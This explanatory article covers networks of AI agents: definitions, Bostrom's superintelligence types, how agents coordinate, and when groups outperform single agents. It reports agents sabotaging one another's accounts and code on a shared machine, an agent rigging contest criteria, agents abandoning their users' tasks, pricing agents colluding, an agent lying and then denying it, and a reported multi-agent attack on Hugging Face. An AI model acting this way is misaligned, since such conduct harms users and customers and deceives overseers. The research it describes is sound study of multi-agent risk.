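# Networked AI systems and whether a distributed intelligence carries different risks from a single machine

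## What counts as a network of AI systems

A network of AI systems is a group of two or more AI agents whose actions affect one another, either because they exchange messages or because they work in a shared environment, such as a set of files, a computer or a market. Software companies now offer these networks as tools for research and programming. In July 2026, hundreds of agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, took part in an attack on another AI company, Hugging Face. Since then, much of the public argument about AI has been about whether many systems acting together are dangerous in a way that one powerful system is not. The answer depends partly on what distinguishes many systems from one, which is less obvious than it seems.

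### Ten agents and one program

A company might assign ten AI agents to repair an accounting program with a long list of known faults. The agents all run on the same model, which is a trained AI program. Here it is a large language model, which produces text and computer code. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Because the weights are a file, many copies of the model can run at once, and each running copy is called an instance. Each instance has its own task and its own record of what it has seen. That record sits in its context window, the stretch of text the model can take into account at one time. Two instances of one model can therefore know different things about the accounting program, even though their training was identical.

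An agent is an instance that pursues a task by taking actions with tools, rather than only answering questions. To fix a fault in a program, for example, it opens a file, changes a line, runs the program's tests and reads the result, then repeats these steps until the fault is fixed. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes this as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLMs are large language models.

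To keep all ten agents from repairing the same line, the company can put one of them in charge. This orchestrator divides the list of faults among subagents, which do the work and report back. The Research feature of Anthropic's Claude models works this way. A lead agent plans a strategy, starts several subagents that search the web at the same time, and assembles an answer from their results. The agents can run on different models. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 led subagents that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.

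The company can also do without a manager. If the agents all look at a common list, take any fault nobody has claimed and leave notes for one another, the group starts to resemble a swarm, though ten agents is rather few for the word. A swarm is a large group of agents that works towards a common end with little or no central direction. The press uses the term more loosely. *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?* (CBS News, 2026) defined a swarm as any group of AIs that work together towards a shared goal, which would include the managed version. The article's comparison with bees, which divide up their work without orders from the queen, fits the narrower definition better.

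Many real teams combine central direction with direct coordination between agents. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for an experimental feature of its programming tool, describes a team lead that creates tasks and teammates that can claim tasks themselves and write to one another directly. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set sixteen agents to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. The agents worked from scratch on one shared body of code, without human intervention. The job took nearly 2,000 sessions, cost $20,000 in fees, and produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build the core of the Linux operating system for three families of processor. The size of such a team depends on what is counted. If every session counts as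 an instance, the sixteen agents amounted to nearly 2,000 instances, or about 125 each.

### Collective intelligence and three kinds of superintelligence

Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems, which may be greater or less than that of its best member. For example, ten agents that keep undoing one another's repairs are less capable together than one careful agent working alone. The idea is much older than computers, and people have applied it to ant colonies, juries and firms. AISafety.info, in *Are corporations superintelligent*, describes corporations as strong examples of collective intelligence but as superintelligent only in a limited sense.

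In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. He distinguishes three forms.

A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example is an emulation, a human brain reproduced in software. An emulation running at ten thousand times the speed of the original brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

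Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. It is strongest on problems that break readily into parts, so that members can work on the parts at the same time and check the results independently. Bostrom's comparison includes existing groups, so today's firms and universities do not qualify, however far they outdo a single person.

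A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in a qualitative sense. It can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, much as people can do tasks that other animals cannot.

In the accounting example, faster chips would move the company slightly towards the speed form, a better model towards the quality form, and more agents, or better organisation of the existing ten, towards the collective form. None of these changes guarantees good judgement. Bostrom points out that a society with more collective intelligence need not be wiser or better off.

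The collective form may not need a category of its own. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, explains his view that the three forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is good at straight away, but not in "indirect reach", since each could eventually bring about the other two. The guide then suggests that a comparable speed intelligence should be able to do anything a collective can, at least as well, because a collective needs a task that can be divided, has to spend time and resources on communication between its parts, and cannot finish any single piece of work as quickly as a faster mind could. Groups do bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, but a single fast system could try different approaches at different times. This argument seems right for systems of equal overall power, but that is rarely the choice available.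 The company in the example can start nine more agents with a sentence of instruction, but it can seldom make its first agent ten times faster.

### From distributed AI to agent teams

Researchers were joining AI programs together long before language models existed. The field of distributed artificial intelligence took shape in the 1970s. It held a series of workshops in the United States between 1978 and 1994, and had its own edited book by 1985. Its researchers borrowed metaphors from sociology, economics and management, while the rest of AI drew on psychology. The field had two branches. Distributed problem solving dealt with programs that share one aim, so the difficulty lay in dividing the problem and combining the partial solutions. Research on multi-agent systems allowed for agents with different interests and goals, which made it hard to get them to coordinate at all.

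Those older agents typically relied on a special communication language. Agents that run on language models can write to each other in ordinary sentences. In Claude Code, for example, a message to a teammate can be plain text that the software writes to a mailbox file. A group can therefore form with little or no planning. Once a user has switched on the team feature, any helper that Claude names starts as a teammate, and Anthropic warns that teams can form when nobody asked for one.

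The old division of distributed AI into distributed problem solving and multi-agent systems still works well. An orchestrator with its subagents is distributed problem solving under a new name, while agents that trade for competing firms are a multi-agent system.

### A scale with four tests

A single large model already runs on many chips, so counting computers does not distinguish one machine from a network. Nick Bostrom's language suggests a scale. In a passage on whether the internet might one day "wake up", quoted on organism.earth, he contrasts a "loosely integrated collective superintelligence" with an "emerging unified super-intellect". The same cables and computers could in principle support either. David Scott Krueger, an AI safety researcher, similarly told CBS News that a hive of bees may be better viewed as having one mind. Whether a group can have goals of its own, which philosophers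 discuss as collective agency, is a separate question. Four rough tests help to place a system on the scale from loose collective to unified intellect.

Shared weights are the easiest to check. If all the parts run the same trained model, they have the same skills and blind spots, so one misleading document may fool them all. When the same fault occurs in many agents at once, it is called a correlated failure.

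AI systems differ in how much memory their parts share. Within a single instance, whatever the model has read stays available to later steps as long as it fits in the context window. Subagents have separate windows, and in Anthropic's Research feature each one summarizes its findings for the lead agent, so most of what a subagent reads never reaches another agent. A shared file or task list falls in between, because every agent can read it but it contains only what agents have written down.

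The parts of a network share a goal if they work towards the same outcome in the world. Giving them identical instructions doesn't guarantee this. Two agents may both be told to get the best price for their client, but if one represents the buyer and the other the seller, they are working against each other.

Common command means that some person or agent can direct all the parts and stop them. In *What is a Singleton*, Bostrom (2005) calls the extreme case a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In small teams, a lead agent may have less command than its title suggests. A lead agent in Claude Code can ask a teammate to shut down, but the teammate may refuse and explain why. The human user can stop the teammate directly. When a teammate sends the lead a plan for approval, the software approves it immediately, without review by the lead, although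 the teammate's edits and commands must still pass the usual permission prompts.

Some awkward cases come out like this:

| Case | Shared weights | Shared memory | Shared goal | Common command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model running on thousands of chips | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thousand copies that never communicate | Yes | No | Depends on their tasks | Only through an operator |
| An orchestrator with subagents | Often | Partly | Yes | Yes, in varying strength |
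| Rival firms' agents in one market | Sometimes | No | No | Hardly |

The chips are the simplest case. When a model is too big for one chip, engineers spread its calculations over many. The chips pass numbers back and forth, but no chip has a task or a record of its own, and none could answer a question alone. If they run one instance together, they are one machine, however large the building. The same hardware can also run thousands of separate instances for thousands of users, which is the second case.

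A thousand copies of a model that never communicate are not a network, since nothing one copy does affects another. But they are not quite independent either, because they share the same flaws. If a thousand unconnected companies each use one copy to repair their accounts software, and the model tends to misread tax dates, all of them could get the same bug. Bostrom counts duplication among the advantages of digital minds, because copies could have well-aligned goals and, in some designs, share memories. In practice, copies are also hard to isolate. Two copies that edit the same file or bid in the same auction affect each other without exchanging messages, which makes them a network.

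An orchestrator with subagents is a network that can look like one machine from outside. A user of Anthropic's Research feature types a question and gets back one answer. In the version Anthropic described in 2025, the lead agent waited for each batch of subagents to finish and could not steer them while they worked, and the subagents could not coordinate with one another. If they could exchange messages and choose their own tasks, the group would be closer to the swarm end of the scale, even with the same model.

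Of the four cases, rival firms' agents are the clearest network, but even they can be less separate than they appear if they share weights. Two competing shops may rent the same model. Their pricing agents would then have no memory, goal or manager in common, but they would have the same blind spots, and a developer that hosts the model could cut both of them off. Loose groups like this are close to those described in the patchwork AGI hypothesis, the idea that general intelligence may first appear spread across many specialised agents.

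The answers do not combine into a single score. The silent copies have identical weights but no shared memory, whereas a team of different models with one well-kept logbook would share most of its memory but little in its weights. Anyone who claims that networks are riskier than single machines should specify which of these four kinds of unity is missing.

### Three meanings of "security code"

A common form of that claim is that a network of AI systems could break "security codes" that would stop a single system. "Security codes" can mean three quite different things.

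It can mean a cipher, a method of scrambling a message so that only someone with a secret number, called the key, can read it. Breaking a cipher means reading the message without having received the key, which is mathematically difficult. Cryptographers measure this difficulty by the work factor, the number of steps the best known attack needs to find the key.

It can also mean a secret that controls access, such as a password, a PIN or the token a program uses to prove to another program that it has permission to enter. An intruder can get hold of one without any mathematics, by stealing it, guessing it, tricking its owner into revealing it, or finding it in a file where someone carelessly left it.

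Or it can mean a rule of conduct that a developer writes for its model. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) contains "hard constraints", things Claude should never do, but it mostly gives reasons and relies on the model's judgement. No technical barrier enforces a written rule like this, so it holds only as far as training has made the model follow it. Anthropic concedes that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals".

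Suppose the accounting program encrypts the payroll file, the company keeps the key on a password-protected server, and the ten agents are instructed not to open payroll data. An agent that finds the password in an old settings file can log in, fetch the key and read every salary. It has used a leaked password and broken its instructions, but it has not weakened the encryption.

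## How separate AI systems coordinate

The ten agents that repair the accounting program can divide the faults through a manager, through notes on a shared list, or by writing to one another directly. If they interact often enough, they may also develop shared habits that nobody designed. And because they all run on one model, they may make the same choice without any contact. Most real groups use several of these mechanisms at once, so removing one can leave the others in place. For example, if a company closes the chat between its agents, they can still read the same files.

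### Central assignment

When an orchestrator assigns the work, a subagent needs only a clear instruction and somewhere to send its answer. The orchestrator's task is harder because it must divide the job before any work has begun. Suppose one wrong tax table causes both a payroll fault and an invoice fault. If the orchestrator assigns these faults to different subagents, each may repair the table differently, and the repairs may conflict.

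Putting one agent in charge may also help less than expected. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gave groups of 10 to 80 Claude agents twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and the group shared a forum and a code repository. Some groups were told only to form teams, some were given a list of roles, and some had a "CEO" agent whose assignments the others were supposed to follow. The games were bad in all three cases. This is weak evidence against management in general, because Anthropic also found that the models had poor taste in games. In addition, a job title in a prompt gives an agent much less control than software that starts each subagent and collects its answer.

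The choice of model mattered more. In groups of 80, agents on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests (proposals to change the shared code), but merged few of them because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most of these conflicts, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 did a lot of work on shared files and also merged a high proportion of its changes.

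### Direct messages

When one agent sends another a message, software copies the text into the receiver's context window, where it affects the receiver's next steps like any other text. Coordination is harder than delivery because the message must also arrive before the receiver commits to a course of action, mean the same thing to both agents, and be trustworthy.

Much of the trouble AI agents have in coordinating comes from deciding what to believe. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes the AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents on models from several makers share a chat, email and documents. In one game, each agent secretly rolled a die every day, and any agent that rolled a one became a saboteur who had to sneak a reference to an egg into the group's code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced in the public chat that it had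 rolled a one, then denied having said so. Another agent produced logs showing the time of the message, but several agents still came to doubt the evidence, and the one that had spotted the confession apologised for spreading unverified information.

Anthropic ran a controlled experiment on a weakness similar to the one seen in the Village, which was not itself a controlled experiment. A listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using only information from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a careful listener could have caught the liar by comparing them, but nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, accuracy fell to about 62% for the Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models.

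Coordination can also fail when every message is honest. In the Village, one agent suggested a scavenger hunt for human players. Within five minutes the others had praised the idea and expanded it into a worldwide project with buried time capsules, environmental sensors and a launch that followed the sun across 24 time zones. The project failed because it had grown too large. Each addition was a sensible reply to the previous message, but no agent checked whether the whole plan was still possible.

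### Traces in a shared environment

Agents can also coordinate through the things they work on. For example, one agent changes a file, and a later agent sees the change and acts differently. Biologists call this stigmergy and use it to explain how termites build mounds without a plan. The agents don't have to communicate directly or run at the same time, but they need a place they can all reach and regularly check, and the traces left there must stay accurate. Agents can use a place their operators didn't provide, as they did with the unsanctioned message board in the Hugging Face attack.

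The simplest way for written records to fail is for nobody to read them. Kozobarich found that the Village agents wrote onboarding guides, histories and lists of lessons, but didn't consult them and relearned the same lessons. The article compares this with TerraLingua, a study in which agents in a simulated world could leave written artifacts. The artifacts made knowledge more stable only when later agents read, changed and recombined them.

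A record that agents do read can do more harm if it is wrong. The Village agents once hallucinated a document that had never existed and spent a day looking for it. When people told them it did not exist, the agents interpreted the correction as gaslighting, because their logs showed a long search. The logs were accurate about the search but were not evidence that the document existed.

An agent can also mistake the traces of other agents' work for an attack. Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same Python backend, the part of a web service that users don't see, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. All three worked on one shared machine, so each found that something kept undoing its work. With every model Anthropic tested, the copies soon treated one another as saboteurs and began to retaliate. During the four-hour episodes,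 agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed rival programs, and disguised their own code as a rival's.

Anthropic ran 120 of these episodes for each model. Some ended by force, when one agent locked the others out, and some by passivity, when all but one gave up. Others ended in a truce, which every agent had to agree to, and the rest never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. However, in some episodes with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out before reversing this and making peace.

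The agents often used traces to make these truces as well. They left apologies and explanations in files and in notes attached to code changes, removed their hostile scripts and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to a contest to see which programming language produced the fastest program. In one of these, the agent assigned to Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust. The other two agents lost and gave up the tasks their users had set.

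### Matching a price without an agreement

AI agents can coordinate through the prices they post as well as through direct messages. Anthropic had between three and eight agents play a Bertrand pricing game, a standard economic model in which sellers compete by setting prices. All the agents paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they quickly colluded. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched prices to the penny by reading a public price list.

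Some invented numbers show why matching can pay. Two shops sell the same lamp, which costs each of them 10. A hundred people buy one every week, all from the cheaper shop, or half from each if the prices are equal. Both shops charge 16, so each sells 50 lamps and earns 300 a week. Shop A now considers a cut to 15. In the first week it would sell all 100 lamps and earn 500, while shop B would sell nothing. Shop B would then have three options for the next nine weeks:

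| Shop B's reply | What follows | B's profit over nine weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at 16 | No sales | 0 |
| Match at 15 | 250 a week | 2,250 |
| Cut to 14, which A matches a week later | 400 in the first week, then 200 a week | 2,000 |

Matching a price cut is the most profitable response, and shop A can work this out in advance. If A cuts its price, it earns 500 in the first week and 250 in each of the next nine, for a total of 2,750. If it leaves the price alone, it earns 3,000 over the same ten weeks. So neither shop cuts its price, and customers keep paying 16 even though the shops have never communicated.

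This result is fragile. If both shops knew which week was the last, a price cut in that week would pay, because the other shop could not respond. A cut would also pay if B lost three weeks of sales before it responded, because A would then earn 3,250. Restraint is also harder with more sellers. With eight shops, each earns only 75 a week at a price of 16, but a cut to 15 still brings in 500 for one week, and it would take 34 weeks of matched prices to cancel the gain. *Institutional AI* (2026) reviews research on simpler pricing programs and likewise reports that the stability of high prices depends on timing and on what the sellers can observe. Anthropic gives one overall result for its groups, so it is unclear whether eight sellers kept prices up as well as three did.

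### Conventions from repeated contact

Some coordination arises without anyone arranging it. People greet each other with a handshake in one place and a bow in another, and each person follows the local custom because the others do. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested whether language models form customs in this way.

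The experiment uses the naming game, in which software picks two agents at random from a population, usually of 24. Each agent chooses a name from a list of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. Each agent's prompt contains its last five encounters, with both choices and the scores. The prompt describes a game with one partner and does not mention a population, and the scoring does not reward agents for choosing a name that everyone shares. The software shuffles the list each time so that the order doesn't favor any letter.

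A shared name emerged anyway. At first, several letters were about equally popular. In a version with two letters, a Llama 3.1 agent that had just matched its partner repeated its letter 99.4% of the time, and one that had failed switched 97.3% of the time. Agents using a slightly more popular letter therefore matched more often and kept using it, which increased its lead. With three of the four models, populations settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round, where a round is as many encounters as there are agents. Llama 2, the least advanced model, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also agreed in a similar number of rounds.

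A population could favor one name even when its agents individually had no initial preference. Offered only Q and M, agents on all four models at first chose each about half the time. But populations of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 settled on M in all 40 runs, and populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 26 of 40. With Llama 3.1, the bias came from how agents reacted to mixed histories. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q returned to M 85% of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M returned to Q only 45% of the time. Testing only the first choices of single agents would have missed this. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) finds that such a bias grows with the size of the group until the same word wins every time.

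A convention breaks down when enough members refuse to follow it. Flint Ashery and colleagues started populations in full agreement on one letter, then added a committed minority of agents that always gave the other letter. The table shows how many committed agents it took to convert the whole group.

| Model | Group size | To overturn Q, the weaker name | To overturn M, the stronger name |
|---|---|---|---|
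| Llama 3 | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any pressure, while Llama 2 groups gave up M only when the "minority" was two-thirds of the population. A similar experiment with people found a threshold of 25%. Each figure comes from ten runs, or only three for Llama 3, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

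How hard a convention is to replace also depends on the alternative. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) calculated that in large groups of DeepSeek agents, a committed minority of 3% could move the group from one word to another, while moving it back took more than 63%. They also found that a minority too small to replace one word with another directly could sometimes move the group to a third word first, and then to the intended one. Fewer than a tenth of the routes through one intermediate word reduced the total number of committed agents required.

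### The same choice without any contact

Agents that share weights, tools and instructions have little to make them differ. In an early version of Anthropic's fantasy-game test, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 chose the name "mvp-game-loop" for their branch (a separate line of work on the code). In a writing workshop where agents had no guidance on subject matter, several in different runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

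Similar behavior can help agents coordinate. If two agents lose contact and each has to guess where the other will save a file, it helps if they make the same guess. But similarity does harm when agents compete for something scarce. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other means of coordination. They soon adopted the same plan, a background program that requested a slot up to thirty times a second. This might have worked for one agent, but together the programs flooded the system. In one run, it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, about one in 20,000.

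Agents that can communicate do not always cooperate. Anthropic had communicating agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. The agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules for shared resources, but adds that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model collaborates.

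### Imitation and test design

Much of this behaviour may have a simpler explanation. Language models learn from text that includes economics textbooks, accounts of price-fixing and research on naming games, so an agent may only be repeating behaviour described in that text. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argued this against Flint Ashery and colleagues in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. They showed the game's instructions to 14 models and asked what the setup resembled. Most models identified it as a coordination game in which repeating a successful choice helps, and many predicted that play would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also objected that a rule in the simulation makes agents keep only the last name that matched, which favours agreement from the start.

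In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answered that agreement within pairs does not explain agreement across a population. If each pair stuck to its first success, different pairs would settle on different letters. Every model they asked also assumed the game had only two players, so the agents were unlikely to be reproducing a known result about populations. A memorised outcome also does not explain why a committed minority can overturn an agreement, or why Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the letter Q unprompted.

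The reply is convincing about which name wins and when it is replaced, but weaker on why agents are inclined to repeat a success at all, which may well come from training. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests an explanation that avoids this dispute. Its naming game used meaningless five-letter labels, with no reward and no stated aim of agreement, and the agents still converged. The paper proposes that language models tend to repeat whatever is most common in their context, more often than its share of that context would warrant. If so, agents can reach consensus by continuing a pattern, without imitating people who form customs or aiming to agree. However, the prompt did mention players who repeatedly choose a label for the same thing, so it may still have revealed what the game was.

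Imitation cannot fully explain coordination on prices, because some of the programs that coordinated used no language and could not have read about cartels. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes experiments by Calvano and colleagues in which learning programs had only their own past profits to go on. The programs still arrived at prices above the competitive level, punished a rival that cut its price, and then returned to the higher price. Language models may need less practice to do this. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises work by Fish and colleagues, who point out that the older programs often needed long training.

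Customers pay the same high price whether an AI system calculated it or imitated a textbook from its training data. The distinction matters for predicting what the system will do, because imitated behaviour may disappear in situations that don't resemble the text.

The complaint about test design applies more strongly to Anthropic's experiments. The researchers supplied the private channel for the sellers, gave three agents contradictory orders without telling them about one another, and left the queue managers no other way to coordinate. The results show what Claude agents can do under those conditions, but not how often the conditions occur. However, Anthropic says that behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the test with contradictory orders.

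Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Microphysics*, defend artificial settings because an experimenter can change one rule at a time, such as who sees which message, whereas observing a live system cannot separate the possible causes. Anthropic did this in its pricing game by removing the private channel. The contradictory-orders test would benefit from a similar comparison in which the agents know about one another from the start, to show how much of the sabotage came from not knowing about the other agents.

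### Agents from different makers

Nearly all of these groups consisted of copies of one model. Flint Ashery and colleagues never mixed models within a population, but Anthropic says that agents in real use presumably "won't all be Claudes".

The few experiments that mix models from different companies suggest that such models can come to share a convention. Minegishi and colleagues put three models of similar size into one population, two from Alibaba and one from Google, and started each with its own label. The groups reached agreement, and the three labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, not far from chance. When models differed in strength, the strongest model's label won most often in all seven model families they tested. Each of those groups contained models from only one family, so it is still unclear whether a stronger model's label would also win against that of a weaker model from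 another company.

*KoAGE* (2026), a study of how language models handle new Korean words, hints that some models lead others in a group. In 32 sessions with groups that mixed four different models, the agents settled on 31 shared names, 25 of which came from GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Flash. Speaking first does not seem to explain most of these outcomes, since the agent that proposed the shared name had spoken first in only eight sessions.

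Separate firms' pricing programs can also raise prices together. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both firms in a local market had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. It is harder to tell whether language models from different makers would do the same in a real market. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that there is little public data because their use for pricing is so recent, and that real firms differ in their models, prompts, update schedules and information. Any of these differences could disrupt the coordination.

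The same-choice results are the least likely to carry over to models from different companies. Eighteen agents chose the same branch name because they had the same weights and almost the same context. Different companies' models would probably choose different names, but they may still share broader habits because their makers train them on much of the same public text.

The truce rates do not transfer to mixed groups either. A truce needs every agent's consent, so the 98% truce rate among three copies of Mythos 5 is a poor guide to what one copy would do against two agents that keep escalating. Anthropic also found that models that are better at carrying out tasks do not necessarily coordinate better and can resort to force more quickly. The strongest agent in a mixed group might make peace or lock the others out.

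## When a group can do more than its best member

A group can outperform its best member by making more attempts, by dividing the work or by combining what its members know. The ten agents repairing the accounting program might all try the same difficult fault until one succeeds. They might each take a different fault and finish sooner. Or one agent might understand the tax table while another has read last year's invoices, so that they could trace an error involving both only by working together.

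Any comparison also has to account for how much computing each side uses. Ten agents cost roughly ten times as much to run as one, so a group may beat a single agent simply because it uses more computing. A stricter comparison gives the single agent the group's whole computing budget, which can be enough for it to outperform a group that would otherwise have beaten it.

### More attempts

If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, then all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For an agent that can repair a difficult fault one time in ten, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 65% of the time, and at least one of twenty succeeds 88% of the time. Each attempt adds less to the chance of success than the one before, from 10 percentage points for the first to less than 4 for the tenth.

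The formula only helps if someone can recognise a success. This is easy when a repair has to pass the program's tests. Ten legal opinions or business plans are of little use if only one is good and the reader can't tell which.

The attempts also have to be independent, and copies of one model often aren't. An average success rate of 10% can come from very different situations:

| Where the 10% comes from | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
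|---|---|---|---|
| Every fault has a 10% chance of repair each time | 10% | 65% | Over 99% |
| One fault in five has a 50% chance, the others none | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Agents always repair one fault in ten, and never the others | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the last case a hundred agents are worth no more than one, because they all succeed and fail on the same faults.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) measures this loss as an effective team size, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their answers, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. When ρ is 0.5, ten agents are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones and thirty to 1.9, and the effective size stays below 2 however many agents are added.

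The experiments used teams of up to 30 agents, mostly running on small open models. The agents answered alone, then twice read the others' answers and revised their own. On hard multiple-choice questions, the effective size levelled off at about 1.2, and the agents agreed almost completely even before communicating. On arithmetic word problems, thirty agents had an effective size of about 6 when they revised their answers without contact, but 1.8 when they debated.

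Losing some of that variety did no harm, since debate moved more agents from wrong answers to right ones than the reverse. But the agents' messages may have contributed little to this improvement. When Bertalanič and Fortuna replaced the messages with answers to unrelated questions, agents on the word problems did about as well as when they reconsidered their own work. Of the changes the researchers tried, only mixing models from different makers raised the limit on how well the group could do.

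Larger models can be just as repetitive. Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, and over half chose a compiler or a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light). Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

### Majority votes

If nobody can check which answer is right, a group can vote. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 when this helps. His jury theorem assumes that an odd number of members choose between two options, one of them correct. It also assumes that each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that their errors are independent. Under these conditions, the majority is right more often than any single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

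If three members decide independently and each is right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. This rises to 75% with eleven members and about 98% with 101. But if each member is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

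Most of this benefit depends on the members making their errors independently. Suppose that on half of all questions, the 101 members rely on the same web page, which is right 60% of the time. They vote alike on those questions, and the majority's overall accuracy falls from 98% to 79%. Adding more members could never raise it above 80%.

Copies of one model have far more in common than agents that have read the same web page. Voting among the copies may still help when their errors are random, but it cannot correct a mistake they all learned in training.

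### Forty-five agents and fifteen software projects

Anthropic tested a group of agents on a task that divides easily, searching for security flaws in software. Forty-five agents searched fifteen open-source projects. Each had the same prompt and its own virtual machine, and they all shared a forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran agents that had no contact with one another and assigned each a part of the code.

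With the Mythos Preview model, the coordinating group used 27 million tokens, the fragments of text in which developers measure a model's work, to find 266 flaws. The independent agents used 6.5 million tokens to find 21. The group used about 100,000 tokens per flaw and the independent agents about 310,000, so the group looks three times as efficient.

Much of this advantage comes from where the agents looked. Anthropic had sent the independent agents to each project's core directories, the folders that hold its main code, while the group could search anywhere. Roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside those directories. If only the flaws inside them are counted, the group used about 200,000 tokens per flaw, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate.

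This correction may understate the group's performance, because it excludes the flaws found outside the core but still counts the resources spent searching there. On the other hand, the independent agents might have done equally well outside the core if Anthropic had assigned them to search there. A test with 45 agents that could search anywhere but not communicate would show how much the forum contributed.

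The two lists of flaws had only 12 entries in common. Although it used four times the tokens, the group missed nine flaws that the independent agents found, so anyone who wants to find as many flaws as possible has reason to use both methods. The agents in the group also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic expects such coordination to overtake uncoordinated search. The model also mattered a great deal, since a coordinating group on Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

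These flaws were in working software, not in a mathematical design such as HAWK, a digital signature scheme that Claude helped to weaken. A single agent can find a flaw confined to one stretch of code by reading that stretch. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that real attacks gain more from coordination. Attackers who work in parallel can do more before the defenders respond. An agent that has found one kind of weakness can also tell another to look for it elsewhere, which makes it easier to combine several flaws into one attack. Anthropic's experiment had no defenders and counted flaws one at a time, so it could not measure either advantage.

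### Dividing one job

Agents that look for separate flaws work independently. In most jobs, agents rely on one another, so the group's result depends on how well the work can be divided among them.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared a single agent with four kinds of team. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design, using six sets of tasks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the independent design, agents worked alone and software joined their answers together. The centralised design had an orchestrator, the decentralised design let agents debate one another, and the hybrid design combined the two. The single agent and every team had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget, so each team member had less computing to use than the single agent.

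| Tasks | One agent's success rate | Highest reported team result | Lowest reported team result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | Centralised, +81% | Independent, +57% |
| Web research | 32% | Decentralised, +9% | Independent, −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | Decentralised, +6% | Independent, −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | Independent, +2% | Centralised, −19% |
| Software repair | 52% | Hybrid, −2% | Independent, −15% |
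| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | Hybrid, −39% | Independent, −70% |

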